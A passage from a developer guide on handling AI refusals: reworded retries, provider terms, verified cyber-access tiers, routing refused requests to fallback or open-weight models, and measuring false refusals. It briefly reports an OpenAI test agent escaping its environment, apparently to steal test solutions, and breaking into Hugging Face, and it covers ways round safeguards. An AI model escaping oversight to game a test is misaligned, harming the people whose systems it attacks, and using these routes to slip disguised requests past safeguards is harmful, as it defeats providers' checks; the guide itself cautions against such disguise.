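| Another refusal | Stops, logs every version and tells the user, or uses a fallback |

Starting a new conversation matters because an earlier refusal can make later ones more likely. On the benchmark prompts, every model that Jordan tested on at least 20 prompts complied less often when the conversation already contained a refused request on another subject. A wrapper that adds "please try again" below the refusal leaves that refusal in the conversation.

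The wrapper is limited to one reworded attempt because rewriting until a request gets through is an automated search for jailbreaks, whatever the developer intended. In most products, the users write the requests. In the invented example of billing and security requests, 26% of refusals were false, so if a wrapper had reworded every refused request, about three quarters of them would have been requests that the provider prohibits.

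After retrying with a reworded prompt, the wrapper has to check the answer against the original task. Otherwise, a program that needs a configuration file might accept an essay about configuration files and record the refusal as resolved.

### Clarifying a request and disguising it

Rewording a request is legitimate when it describes the request more accurately, but it becomes evasion if it hides or falsifies something the provider would use to decide. A change counts as clarification if the provider would still allow the request after seeing the old version, the new version and the real purpose together. For example, saying that a log comes from the company's own server passes this test if it is true, while inventing a job title fails it even if the task is harmless.

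Leaving out a true statement is harder to judge. A student who deletes the name of a contest from a prompt hasn't lied, and people don't have to explain why they want help with a firewall. But some tasks are acceptable only for people with permission, and removing every sign that a task is one of these withholds information the provider needs. For these tasks, the honest option is verified access, where the provider checks that the user has permission instead of trusting a sentence in a prompt.

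Providers' terms also limit what developers may try, though the wording varies. In 2025, Anthropic's usage policy banned deliberately bypassing its guardrails to get harmful output without its authorisation. OpenAI's terms of use banned bypassing its safety measures whether or not the output was harmful, and Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI banned getting around its safety filters. A developer who writes a prompt to slip a harmless request past a classifier could therefore break OpenAI's terms while staying within the wording of Anthropic's. Clarifying a request does not bypass the safeguard, because the safeguard still checks it, with better information.

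Repeated rewording can also put an organisation's access to OpenAI's models at risk, because a wrapper that sends five variants of each refused request makes an innocent user's traffic look more like an attacker's.

### Adjustable filters

Google and Microsoft let developers change some of their filters. In the Gemini API, developers can set a threshold for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Google leaves these filters off by default for recent Gemini models, but other protections, such as those against child sexual abuse material, stay on regardless of the developer's settings.

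The setting can therefore remove few refusals. In Jordan's screen, the two Gemini models wrote nearly all of their refusals themselves. Switching the filters off would have removed less than 3% of either model's refusals, even if every stop by Google's systems had come from an adjustable filter. Changing the threshold does not help a developer who gets a written refusal from Gemini.

In Azure OpenAI, customers choose how severe content about hate, sex, violence or self-harm has to be before the filter blocks it. They can adjust these thresholds freely but need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off. Adjustable thresholds are useful for products that routinely handle upsetting material, such as a tool for content moderators or an editing tool for crime writers. They do little for security engineers and biologists, whose subjects fall outside the four categories, and they don't change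 the OpenAI model's own refusals.

### Verified access

For security work, the main way to loosen a provider's safeguards is to apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026, and these were the terms in December:

| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
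| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing (attacking a system with permission), exploit development | Organisations | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

The programme covers Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Red Team Access must also supply evidence. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation, for instance, must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US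 government.

Not every blocked developer needs verification. Anthropic says developers can use its generally available models to review code and patch known issues without it. That seems to cover techtipsy's one-line fix, so he needed a way to report the refusal as a mistake. His request about public attack code is closer to what the programme is for. It might count as confirming a vulnerability, which Defense Access allows, or as exploit development, which would require Red Team Access, available only to organisations.

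The waiting time he complained about has changed several times. In July Anthropic aimed to answer within two business days. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed seven, and by December the target for Defense Access was back to two days. Even two days is too long for a team responding to an attack, so a company that expects to need access should apply in advance. Applicants for the higher tiers who qualify for a lower one can use it while they wait, and anyone turned down can reapply after seven days.

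techtipsy also objects to showing identification at all. He points out that nobody asks for his ID when he buys a knife, and that criminals simply use models without safeguards. In Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* the company gives its reasons as preventing abuse, enforcing its policies and meeting legal obligations. His argument holds for attackers who can do what they want with a freely available model. It doesn't cover those who would gain from a more capable one, so the value of the checks depends on how far Anthropic's restricted models are ahead of the open alternatives.

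The ID checks also raise privacy concerns. When they arrived in April 2026, TechRadar reported that some users feared Anthropic would store their data and use it for other purposes, which Anthropic denied. A contractor called Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images to its own systems, though it can look at the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic also says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is, but Persona may use it for the narrow purpose of improving its fraud prevention.

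Data retention is a harder problem for companies that have promised their own customers that no provider will keep their data. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, organisations with a zero-data-retention arrangement could not join in April. By July, Anthropic let them set up a separate workspace with retention switched on. Since October, organisations with a retention exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can keep it while using the programme. Everyone else has to accept retention, which Anthropic says it needs to monitor for misuse and detect bad actors. techtipsy's complaint in November that applicants forfeit any exemption is therefore true only for companies without a Fable or Mythos exemption. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

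Anthropic prohibits some uses even for approved users, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. In an email to a customer dated 2 September, Anthropic (2026) said it would also keep blocking ransomware development, whatever the customer's status. Approved users can still meet false refusals in work that their tier allows. They can report these through a form provided in the email, and Anthropic says staff will review the specific block.

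Developers also have to adapt their code to use the programme. On Anthropic's own API, an administrator has to assign the access to a non-default workspace, and a program that keeps using its old workspace will get the same refusals as before. Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access works only with API keys that expire within seven days. After that date it won't accept API keys at all, so a wrapper will have to get short-lived credentials another way. The higher tiers already require this.

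Some organisations can't get access even with a well-documented application. Anthropic considers the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access after granting it.

OpenAI introduced a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can request access for a team. OpenAI still applies its usage policies and aims to prevent data theft, malware creation and unauthorised or destructive testing.

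The biggest gap for developers is in access for products. Anthropic's approval covers security work on an organisation's own code and systems. A firm that wants to use the access for clients needs separate permission for each service, which takes about a week to get, and its staff must review the work before the client sees it. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers write their own prompts, so the developer of a security chatbot can't apply to exempt its users from the standard safeguards.

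## Sending a refused request to another model

A developer who can't get verified access, or can't wait for it, can send the refused request to a different model within seconds. Anthropic has built this kind of fallback into its API. The developer can also fall back to another company's model, which is subject to that company's policy and filters.

### One request, from refusal to answer

Suppose a company runs an assistant for its system administrators on Claude Opus 5.5. An administrator asks it to scan a compiled program, meaning one without readable source code, for vulnerabilities. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic lists this kind of scan among the tasks that can trigger its cyber classifier.

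The classifier stops the request before Opus 5.5 writes anything. Normally the company's software would then receive an empty response with the stop reason "refusal" and the category "cyber". But the developer has set `fallbacks` to "default" in the request, so the API picks another model based on the category and sends it the same request. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged cyber requests go from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8. The API probably routes them the same way, although Anthropic doesn't publish its default routing for each model.

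Opus 4.8 answers, and the software gets a single response. The `model` field names Opus 4.8 instead of the model the software asked for. A `fallback` block at the start of the content records which model declined, which one took over and the category of the refusal. The `usage.iterations` list gives the token counts for each attempt. If Opus 4.8 had refused as well, the software would have received that refusal.

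The administrator then asks a follow-up question. The conversation still contains the flagged request, so Opus 5.5's classifier would probably stop it again. The API therefore sends the follow-up and any later questions straight to Opus 4.8 for about an hour, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. It identifies the conversation by a hash, a short fingerprint of the text so far, and doesn't store the text itself. Developers can't fully rely on sticky routing, because the API may try the original model again at any time. Questions unrelated to security also go to the weaker model, so it makes sense to start a new conversation for a new subject.

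The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a harmless question can be sent to the weaker model because of a document the assistant opened.

The fallback model and the charge both depend on the category. For Opus 5.5, the rules are:

| Category | Fallback model in Anthropic's apps | Charge for a refusal before any output |
|---|---|---|
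| Cyber harm | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biological harm | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Development of competing AI models | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Extraction of internal reasoning | None | Yes |
| General harms | Not listed | No |

When a category has no recommended fallback, the refusal stands. For reasoning extraction, the developer has to change the prompt. The words that caused the refusal may be in the standing instructions or a tool description rather than the user's message. The developer can still ask for a short explanation or a summary of the model's actions.

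Only a classifier stop triggers Anthropic's fallback. If Opus 5.5 is overloaded, the API returns an error, and if the model writes a refusal itself, the API delivers it like any other answer. Classifier stops made up only about half of Opus 5's refusals in Jordan's screen, so this fallback would not have caught the other half. Developers need separate code to detect written refusals and resend those requests.

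### Three ways to build it

The administrator's company used server-side fallback, in which Anthropic's API resends a refused request to another model within the same call. Anthropic also offers *middleware*, code in its client library that sits between the program and the API and resends refused requests. Developers who use neither can write the retry themselves.

| | Server-side | Client library | By hand |
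|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Claude API and the Anthropic-managed version on Google Cloud | Any platform that the library supports | Anywhere |
| Choice of fallback model | Anthropic's default, or a list of up to three | The developer's list | The developer's code |
| Staying on the fallback model | About an hour, not guaranteed | While requests share a state object | As long as the code keeps using it |
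| Discount for lost cache | Automatic | Automatic | The code has to claim it |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Not available | Available, no discount | Available, no discount |

With server-side fallback, a team can name its own fallback models instead of using the default, which changes whenever Anthropic's recommendations do. Naming them keeps the team on models it has tested, but there are few to choose from. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 5 or Opus 4.8, Opus 5 only to Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5.5 only to Sonnet 5.

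A named list can also break requests that worked before. With one small exception, every model on the list must support every feature the request uses. Otherwise the API rejects the request at the start, even if the original model would have answered it. A team that adds a model to the list should therefore rerun its ordinary requests as well as the refused ones.

The middleware is useful on cloud platforms without server-side fallback. The developer configures it once, and it tries the listed models in turn until one answers. If they all refuse, it returns the last refusal. A state object records which model answered, so that the rest of the conversation stays with that model. Each conversation needs its own state object, because if all users shared one, a single refusal could move everyone to the weaker model.

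To retry by hand, a developer checks for the stop reason "refusal", sends the same request with a different model name, and stays on that model for the rest of the conversation. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes this method for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies.

Whichever method the developer uses, the fallback model usually doesn't get the original model's reasoning. For example, Opus 4.8 can't read Opus 5.5's earlier reasoning, so the API drops it. A fallback model that takes over halfway through a long task has the messages and tool results but may have to work out the plan again.

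### Refusals partway through an answer, and in batches

If the classifier stops a streamed answer before any text appears, the user only notices a longer wait. If it stops the answer later, the fallback model continues from the partial text, and the user gets one reply written by two models. Continuing from the partial text is an exception to Anthropic's advice to discard partial answers.

When a fallback model takes over partway through a streamed answer, the start of the stream still lists the original model. A program that records the model only at that point will attribute an answer that Opus 4.8 finished to Opus 5.5, so it also has to read the `fallback` block. Without streaming, the API drops the partial text and the fallback model starts again, so the whole answer comes from one model.

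Agents need more care because a partial answer may include a request to run a tool. Anthropic tells developers to remove the original model's calls to their own tools when they send the conversation back after a handoff. If the program has already acted on one of those calls, for example by sending an email, the fallback model has no record of it and may call the email tool again. It's safer to wait until the response ends before running any tool.

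Server-side fallback doesn't work in batches, and any batch item that includes the `fallbacks` setting returns an error. The developer has to find the refusals in the results and resubmit those requests to another model, either individually or as a new batch. Refused batch items also don't qualify for the cache discount.

### What Anthropic charges

Anthropic doesn't charge for a refusal that comes before any output if the response gives no category. When it does charge for such a refusal, it bills the input as it would for a normal request. If the classifier stops an answer partway through, the developer pays for the input and the text produced so far, whatever the category. The developer also pays for the fallback model's answer, at that model's rates. Even free refusals count towards the developer's rate limit.

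Anthropic says it charges for some refusals in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Presumably the idea is that attackers could otherwise test thousands of variants of a dangerous request for free.

The charge alone looks like a weak deterrent. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At the input price, sending 10,000 variants of a 2,000-token request would cost $160. An honest biology company pays the same rate for its false refusals, but a short request costs it less than two cents.

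Switching to a fallback model costs more in a long conversation because each model has its own *prompt cache*. A provider can use this cache to store the work a model has already done on the conversation, so that the model doesn't have to process it all again at every turn. The fallback model has to start from nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $0.20 per million tokens for reading from the cache, so reading a conversation of 100,000 tokens costs 2 cents per turn. Opus 4.8's normal input price is $5 per million tokens, according to a July price list by the cost-tracking company Finout, so processing the same conversation from scratch would cost about 50 cents.

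Anthropic's *fallback credit* refunds the difference. The refusal comes with a code that the developer's program includes in the retry, and Anthropic then bills the retry as if the conversation had been on the fallback model all along. The program has to use the code within five minutes, and everything that shapes the prompt has to match the refused request exactly. A wrapper that rewords the request before sending it to the fallback model therefore loses the credit, as does an application that waits more than five minutes for the user to approve the switch.

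In rare cases, the developer can't claim the credit on any retry because the request forces a particular output format or tool and the refusal came after Anthropic's servers ran a tool, such as a web search. The developer can still retry without the code, but the tools run again and Anthropic charges for them again.

### Falling back through a gateway

Anthropic's own fallback only sends requests to other Claude models. To use another company's model, developers often use a gateway such as LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes separate fallbacks for conversations too long for the model, content-policy violations and all other errors.

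LiteLLM's content-policy fallback starts when LiteLLM raises a `ContentPolicyViolationError`. This suits providers that return an error for a filtered prompt, such as Azure OpenAI, and LiteLLM's documentation shows a fallback from Azure to Claude. The fallback probably doesn't work for refusals that arrive as successful responses with HTTP status 200. LiteLLM converts each provider's stop reason into a standard value, such as `content_filter`, and returns it in an ordinary response without raising an error. A change to LiteLLM's code, *fix(utils.py): don't raise error on openai content filter during streaming*, removed the error for streamed OpenAI answers that the filter cuts off.

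A test can miss this problem. One of LiteLLM's examples for Claude simulates a refusal by raising an error that mentions the content filtering policy. The fallback works in that test, but a real stop by Claude's classifier returns status 200 rather than an error. LiteLLM also recommends testing with a request that the provider actually rejects, which is the better check.

To catch written refusals, a developer can give LiteLLM a function that reads the reply after each call. If the function returns "false", LiteLLM treats the call as failed and tries the fallback. The function in LiteLLM's example looks for the phrase "i don't think i can answer" with a lower-case "i", so it misses the phrase in normal spelling unless LiteLLM converts the reply to lower case first. It also misses classifier stops, because they come with empty text.

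This is what the documented behaviour implies for each kind of refusal:

| Refusal | Anthropic's server-side fallback | LiteLLM's content-policy fallback | LiteLLM's phrase rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's filter stops a prompt (status 400) | Doesn't apply | Starts | No reply to read |
| Claude's classifier stops a prompt (status 200, no text) | Starts, if the category has a fallback | Probably doesn't start | Doesn't start |
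| A filter cuts off an OpenAI answer (status 200) | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't start | Only if the remaining text contains the phrase |
| The model writes a refusal (status 200) | Doesn't start | Doesn't start | Starts if the phrase matches |

A developer who uses Claude through LiteLLM can have their own program check each response for `content_filter` and, when it appears, resend the request to another model.

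Switching companies causes other problems. Another provider can't decrypt the hidden reasoning from earlier turns, so LiteLLM drops it, as Anthropic does between many of its own models. The developer also needs permission to send the data to the new provider. LiteLLM can restrict requests to servers in the EU, which would matter to someone like techtipsy, but only if the developer sets the region and turns on the checks that run before each call.

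sm1ck, in *When the LLM Refuses*, gives figures for one such chain at HoneyChat, a companion chatbot with about 300 daily users. Between 2% and 8% of model calls end in a refusal or a filter stop. Keeping usable partial text and then trying two backup models recovered about 70% of them. Each refusal led to three or four extra calls, according to the post, although the chain it describes has only two backup models. At 3.5 extra calls per refusal and a 70% success rate, each rescued answer costs five calls. HoneyChat stopped running the chain for non-paying users, whose rescue calls had become a meaningful share of its spending. These are the developer's own numbers, and the post doesn't explain how anyone decided that most of the refusals were false.

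### Does OpenAI switch models by itself?

In February 2026, OpenAI's monitors rerouted high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity tasks. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, API logs showed which model had responded. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, was also due to display a notice, but at first only a test version of its command-line program did. OpenAI's current API documentation describes errors instead of rerouting.

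Some users noticed the change before they were notified of it. In *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News thread, a Codex user wrote on 12 February that the tool had suddenly become much slower and had a "very different feeling". The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. A follow-up in the thread reports that the switching came back even though its writer had completed OpenAI's identity check.

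Later, in June, OpenAI let Codex users choose between waiting and retrying with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model, when a GPT-5.6 request needed extra safety checks. OpenAI said this control would not switch models silently. By the end of July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* mentioned only that an answer might take longer or not appear.

When an action by GPT-6 Astra is flagged, ChatGPT and Codex may ask the user to review it, while in the API the task stops, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* described the `cyber_policy` error but did not mention switching to another model. Organisations with a zero-data-retention arrangement can get this error for a single suspicious request, even in the middle of a streamed answer. If OpenAI has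 revoked a customer's access to the affected models, the fallback has to be a model outside the restriction or one from another company.

It's less clear what happens inside ChatGPT. In the forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, users claim that OpenAI gives them a smaller model than the one they selected without telling them. A reply, apparently from OpenAI, says that access to some models may be limited temporarily because of account activity, and that the company can't give details of these checks. The reply doesn't confirm the users' claim or give them a way to test it.

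### Recording which model answered

Researchers who test models need to know which model produced each answer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds Inspect, a program for running such tests. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains how Inspect uses Anthropic's server-side fallback and what Inspect records.

Suppose researchers give Fable 5 a set of 100 security tasks. The classifier stops 30 of them, and the model solves 56 of the other 70. If refused tasks score zero, the result is 56%. If Opus 4.8 takes over the 30 refused tasks and solves 12, the result is 68%, but that is the combined score of two models. Fable 5 scored 80% on the tasks it attempted, which could overestimate its ability on the full set if the refused tasks were harder.

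All three numbers can be useful. A company choosing a product may want to know what the combination can do. A researcher measuring how dangerous Fable 5 could be needs to keep the refused tasks separate. Nobody can tell the numbers apart without a record of refusals and fallbacks.

Inspect therefore records which model the researcher requested and which model answered. It marks the handoff in the conversation and counts the fallbacks in each task, so researchers can filter them out. It also records turns that sticky routing sent straight to the fallback model, even though no model refused in those turns.

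When no fallback model answers, Inspect by default treats the refusal as an ordinary output. The task usually scores zero, the same as a genuine failure. Researchers can turn on the `fail_on_refusal` option, which makes a refused task end in an error. By default, the first such error stops the whole test, so they also need to set Inspect to continue after errors. The option can also apply to the model that grades the answers, and researchers may want to set it separately for that model.

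The choice of agent also affects the result, because agents can handle the same refusal differently. One of Inspect's built-in agents retries a refused step three times, while another retries only if the researcher sets it to.

Inspect's cost estimates can be too low when Anthropic charges for a refusal and a fallback model then answers. Inspect leaves out the charge for the refusal because, according to UK AISI, the API doesn't give the original refusal's category in these cases. A spending limit on a biology test would then allow more spending than the researcher intended. Anthropic's November documentation shows the category in the `fallback` block, so UK AISI may be able to fix this.

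### Capacity, cost and delay for 100,000 requests

If a product sends 100,000 requests a day to Fable 5.2 and the model's classifier declines 2% of them, 2,000 requests go to the fallback model, Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 declines a fifth of those, it answers 1,600 and leaves 400 unanswered, so the share of unanswered requests falls from 2% to 0.4%. This example assumes that fallback works the same way for Fable 5.2 as for Fable 5.1, because Anthropic's November list of models with fallback doesn't yet include Fable 5.2.

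Opus 4.8 needs enough capacity for all 2,000 requests, because even those it declines count towards its rate limit. If the limit lets through only half of them, Opus 4.8 answers 800 and leaves 1,200 unanswered instead of 400. The limit also has to cover bursts. Spread evenly, 2,000 requests a day are fewer than two a minute, but if a tenth of them arrive within ten minutes, the rate is 20 a minute. With sticky routing, if each of the 1,600 rescued conversations continues for five more turns within the hour, Opus 4.8 receives another 8,000 requests.

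This cost estimate is based on requests with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, with nothing cached and any refusal coming before the model writes anything. At the prices above, an answer costs 3.6 cents from Fable 5.2 and 2.25 cents from Opus 4.8.

| Item | If no refusal is in a charged category | If every refusal is |
|---|---|---|
| 98,000 answers from Fable 5.2 | $3,528 | $3,528 |
| 2,000 refusals by Fable 5.2 | $0 | $32 |
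| 1,600 answers from Opus 4.8 | $36 | $36 |
| 400 refusals by Opus 4.8 | $0 | $4 |
| Total | $3,564 | $3,600 |

The retries cost $36 to $40, about 1% of the bill. Even if the provider charges for every refusal, the total is no higher than if Fable 5.2 had answered all 100,000 requests. So for short requests like these, cost is a poor reason not to use a fallback.

Refusals partway through an answer cost more. If Fable 5.2 writes 400 tokens before the classifier stops it, the developer pays 3.2 cents for the abandoned attempt and 2.25 cents for a complete answer from Opus 4.8. The total is almost 5.5 cents, about 50% more than a normal answer.

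The delay is hard to estimate because Anthropic doesn't publish how long a classifier stop takes. If it takes two seconds, each of the 2,000 users waits two seconds longer, but the average over all requests rises by only 0.04 seconds. A chart of average response times would hardly change, so the team should measure fallback requests separately.

Again, a refusal partway through a response is worse, because it adds more delay. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Opus 5's output speed as 52.8 tokens per second. At that speed, a 500-token response takes about 9.5 seconds. If the original model first writes 400 tokens that the API discards, and the fallback model is equally fast, the total is about 17 seconds. With streaming, the fallback model continues from the partial text, which avoids most of the extra wait.

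### Failures that don't cause an error

A fallback can stop working without any error in the logs. Most of the failures below come from Anthropic's list of common mistakes.

| Failure | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The program retries the same model | Several refusals in a row for one request, all from one model | Change the model name before resending |
| Subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) have no fallback | The main conversation looks fine, but parts of the work are missing | Set a fallback on every call, including those made inside tools |
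| Code that resends a request after a server error leaves out the fallback | Refusals only on second attempts or in background jobs | Use the same request settings everywhere |
| One retry allowance covers a whole turn | The first refusal in a turn gets an answer and later ones don't | Give each request its own allowance |
| The fallback model has reached its rate limit | Unanswered refusals rise at busy times, and a field called `recommended_model` names a model to try | Raise the limit or retry later |
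| The fallback model gives worse answers | No errors and few refusals, but more complaints or corrections | Compare results by answering model |

Anthropic recommends logging each refusal and each answer from a fallback model as separate events, and setting an alert on the gap between the two counts. For example, with 2,000 refusals and 1,600 fallback answers, the normal gap is 400, or 20% of refusals. The gap grows if subagents lose their fallback or Opus 4.8 reaches its limit.

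Sticky routing, which sends follow-up turns straight to the fallback model, can hide unanswered refusals in a developer's totals. Anthropic suggests identifying fallback answers by an entry called `fallback_message`, but these follow-up turns have that entry too. A conversation with one refusal and nine follow-up turns would count as one refusal and ten fallback answers, and the nine extra answers would offset nine unanswered refusals elsewhere. The program should therefore count a fallback answer only if another model declined in the same turn. It also has to check the final stop reason, because the entry appears even when the fallback model refuses.

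The alert is reliable only when it is based on enough refusals. If 20% of refused requests normally go unanswered, and the outcomes are independent, 200 refusals would leave between 29 and 51 unanswered about 95% of the time. An alert set at 60, or 30%, would rarely go off by chance. With only 20 refusals, 30% is six unanswered requests instead of the expected four, which often happens by chance.

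A gap alert can't detect lower quality, since a poor answer closes the gap as well as a good one does. To detect it, the team has to track what share of all answers comes from the fallback model and how good those answers are. The fallback model mostly gets requests about security or biology, which may be harder, so comparing the two models' ordinary traffic isn't enough. It is fairer to give both models the same permitted tasks from these fields and compare their results on the tasks both answered.

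## Running an open-weight model on one's own machines

Developers who run an open-weight model themselves are no longer subject to a provider's filters, but they take over the work the provider used to do. In July 2026, one company switched to running its own open-weight model during a security incident.

### The Hugging Face case

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish and download AI models and datasets. Between 9 and 13 July, an AI agent broke into its production systems. OpenAI had been testing the agent's hacking ability when the agent escaped the test environment, apparently to steal the test's solutions. Hugging Face didn't know this when it began to investigate. It had a log of more than 17,000 actions, some of them decoys.

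Hugging Face first described the incident on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its responders wanted AI agents to read the whole log, reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The responders then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own infrastructure. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and the attacker's data and the credentials in it stayed on the company's systems.

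The first account didn't name the providers, as The Stack noted at the time. Hugging Face published a longer technical report on 27 July. The report named Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and said they "refused a large part of that work", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). That claim is narrower than the first account's statement that using hosted models "did not work", because it implies that the models did some of the analysis.

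In the later report, Hugging Face says it recovered about 17,600 actions and used open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2, to decipher most of the attacker's encrypted payloads (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the responders used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had published, and that the model also helped them build an interface for reading the attacker's traces.

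These may not strictly have been false refusals, since Anthropic now puts incident response and malware analysis under Defense Access. Even if Anthropic had met its target at the time, an application made during the incident would have taken most of the three days between the end of the attack and Hugging Face's first account.

Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in the story. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, points out that chief executive Clem Delangue's business is built around open-source AI and that he has opposed restrictions on such models. The evidence for the refusals is the company's own account, and its phrase "a large part" is not a measurement. But the company wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers. It advised other defenders to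 have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident.

### Who else has switched

In other reports, individuals and firms describe their own experience. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a second-hand news report from 27 July, cites Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of the exploit research company Crowdfense. He said his colleagues use hosted models mainly for reverse engineering and do their vulnerability research and exploit development on local systems. Its interviews probably come from an English-language article excerpted in OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*.

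Stagno said the reason was secrecy. An unknown vulnerability can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and Crowdfense doesn't want the material to leave its infrastructure, so it might work locally even if hosted models never refused. Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, does blame refusals. He told the same reporter that providers' policies push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open-weight models such as the GLM family.

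In The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, a writer says their team recently had its "own version of Hugging Face's experience". techtipsy describes a similar experience, except that he used GLM 5.3 on someone else's servers. People who switch have more reason to talk about it than people who stay, so a handful of such accounts can't show how common switching is or whether it is increasing.

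### How far open-weight models lag behind

Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private. Researchers often measure the gap by how long ago the best closed models performed as well as today's best open-weight model. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average gap since January at four months on its general capability index.

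The best description of the gap in cybersecurity is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

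Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months on 16 October, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. This doesn't prove the gap has widened since July, because Epoch AI and UK AISI use different tests. The true gap may be larger than some of these figures suggest. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

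An average lag hides large differences between tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in July. These are some of the scores, in percent, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported bugs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
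| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits for known flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

A company that switched to GLM-5.2 would lose little when answering science questions but a lot when moving a program to another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that models can't have trained on it, although Z.ai claims that the model's coding ability lies between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

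For security work, the table overstates what ordinary customers would lose by switching to an open-weight model, because CAISI turned off the closed models' external safeguards for these tests. Customers without verified access get the safeguarded versions, which may refuse the same tasks. They cannot use some of the strongest models at all. For example, OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. For a blocked developer, the relevant comparison is between the open-weight model and whichever hosted model will do the work.

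### Preparing a model before it is needed

A team should start by testing candidate models on its own tasks. A security team could give each model the logs from two or three past incidents it already understands, and check whether the model finds the right entry point and the stolen credentials. A plausible but wrong timeline of an attack is worse than a refusal, because responders may act on it.

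GLM-5.2 has the permissive MIT licence, according to Forkast, so companies can use it commercially and alter it. But the licence doesn't settle every legal question. James (2026) describes Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, as blacklisted in *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, and TechRadar's *In a twist of irony a Chinese open source GLM-5.2 AI model* reports that Washington was considering broader restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A company with government customers should ask its lawyers before building on a Chinese model, and keep a second model in reserve.

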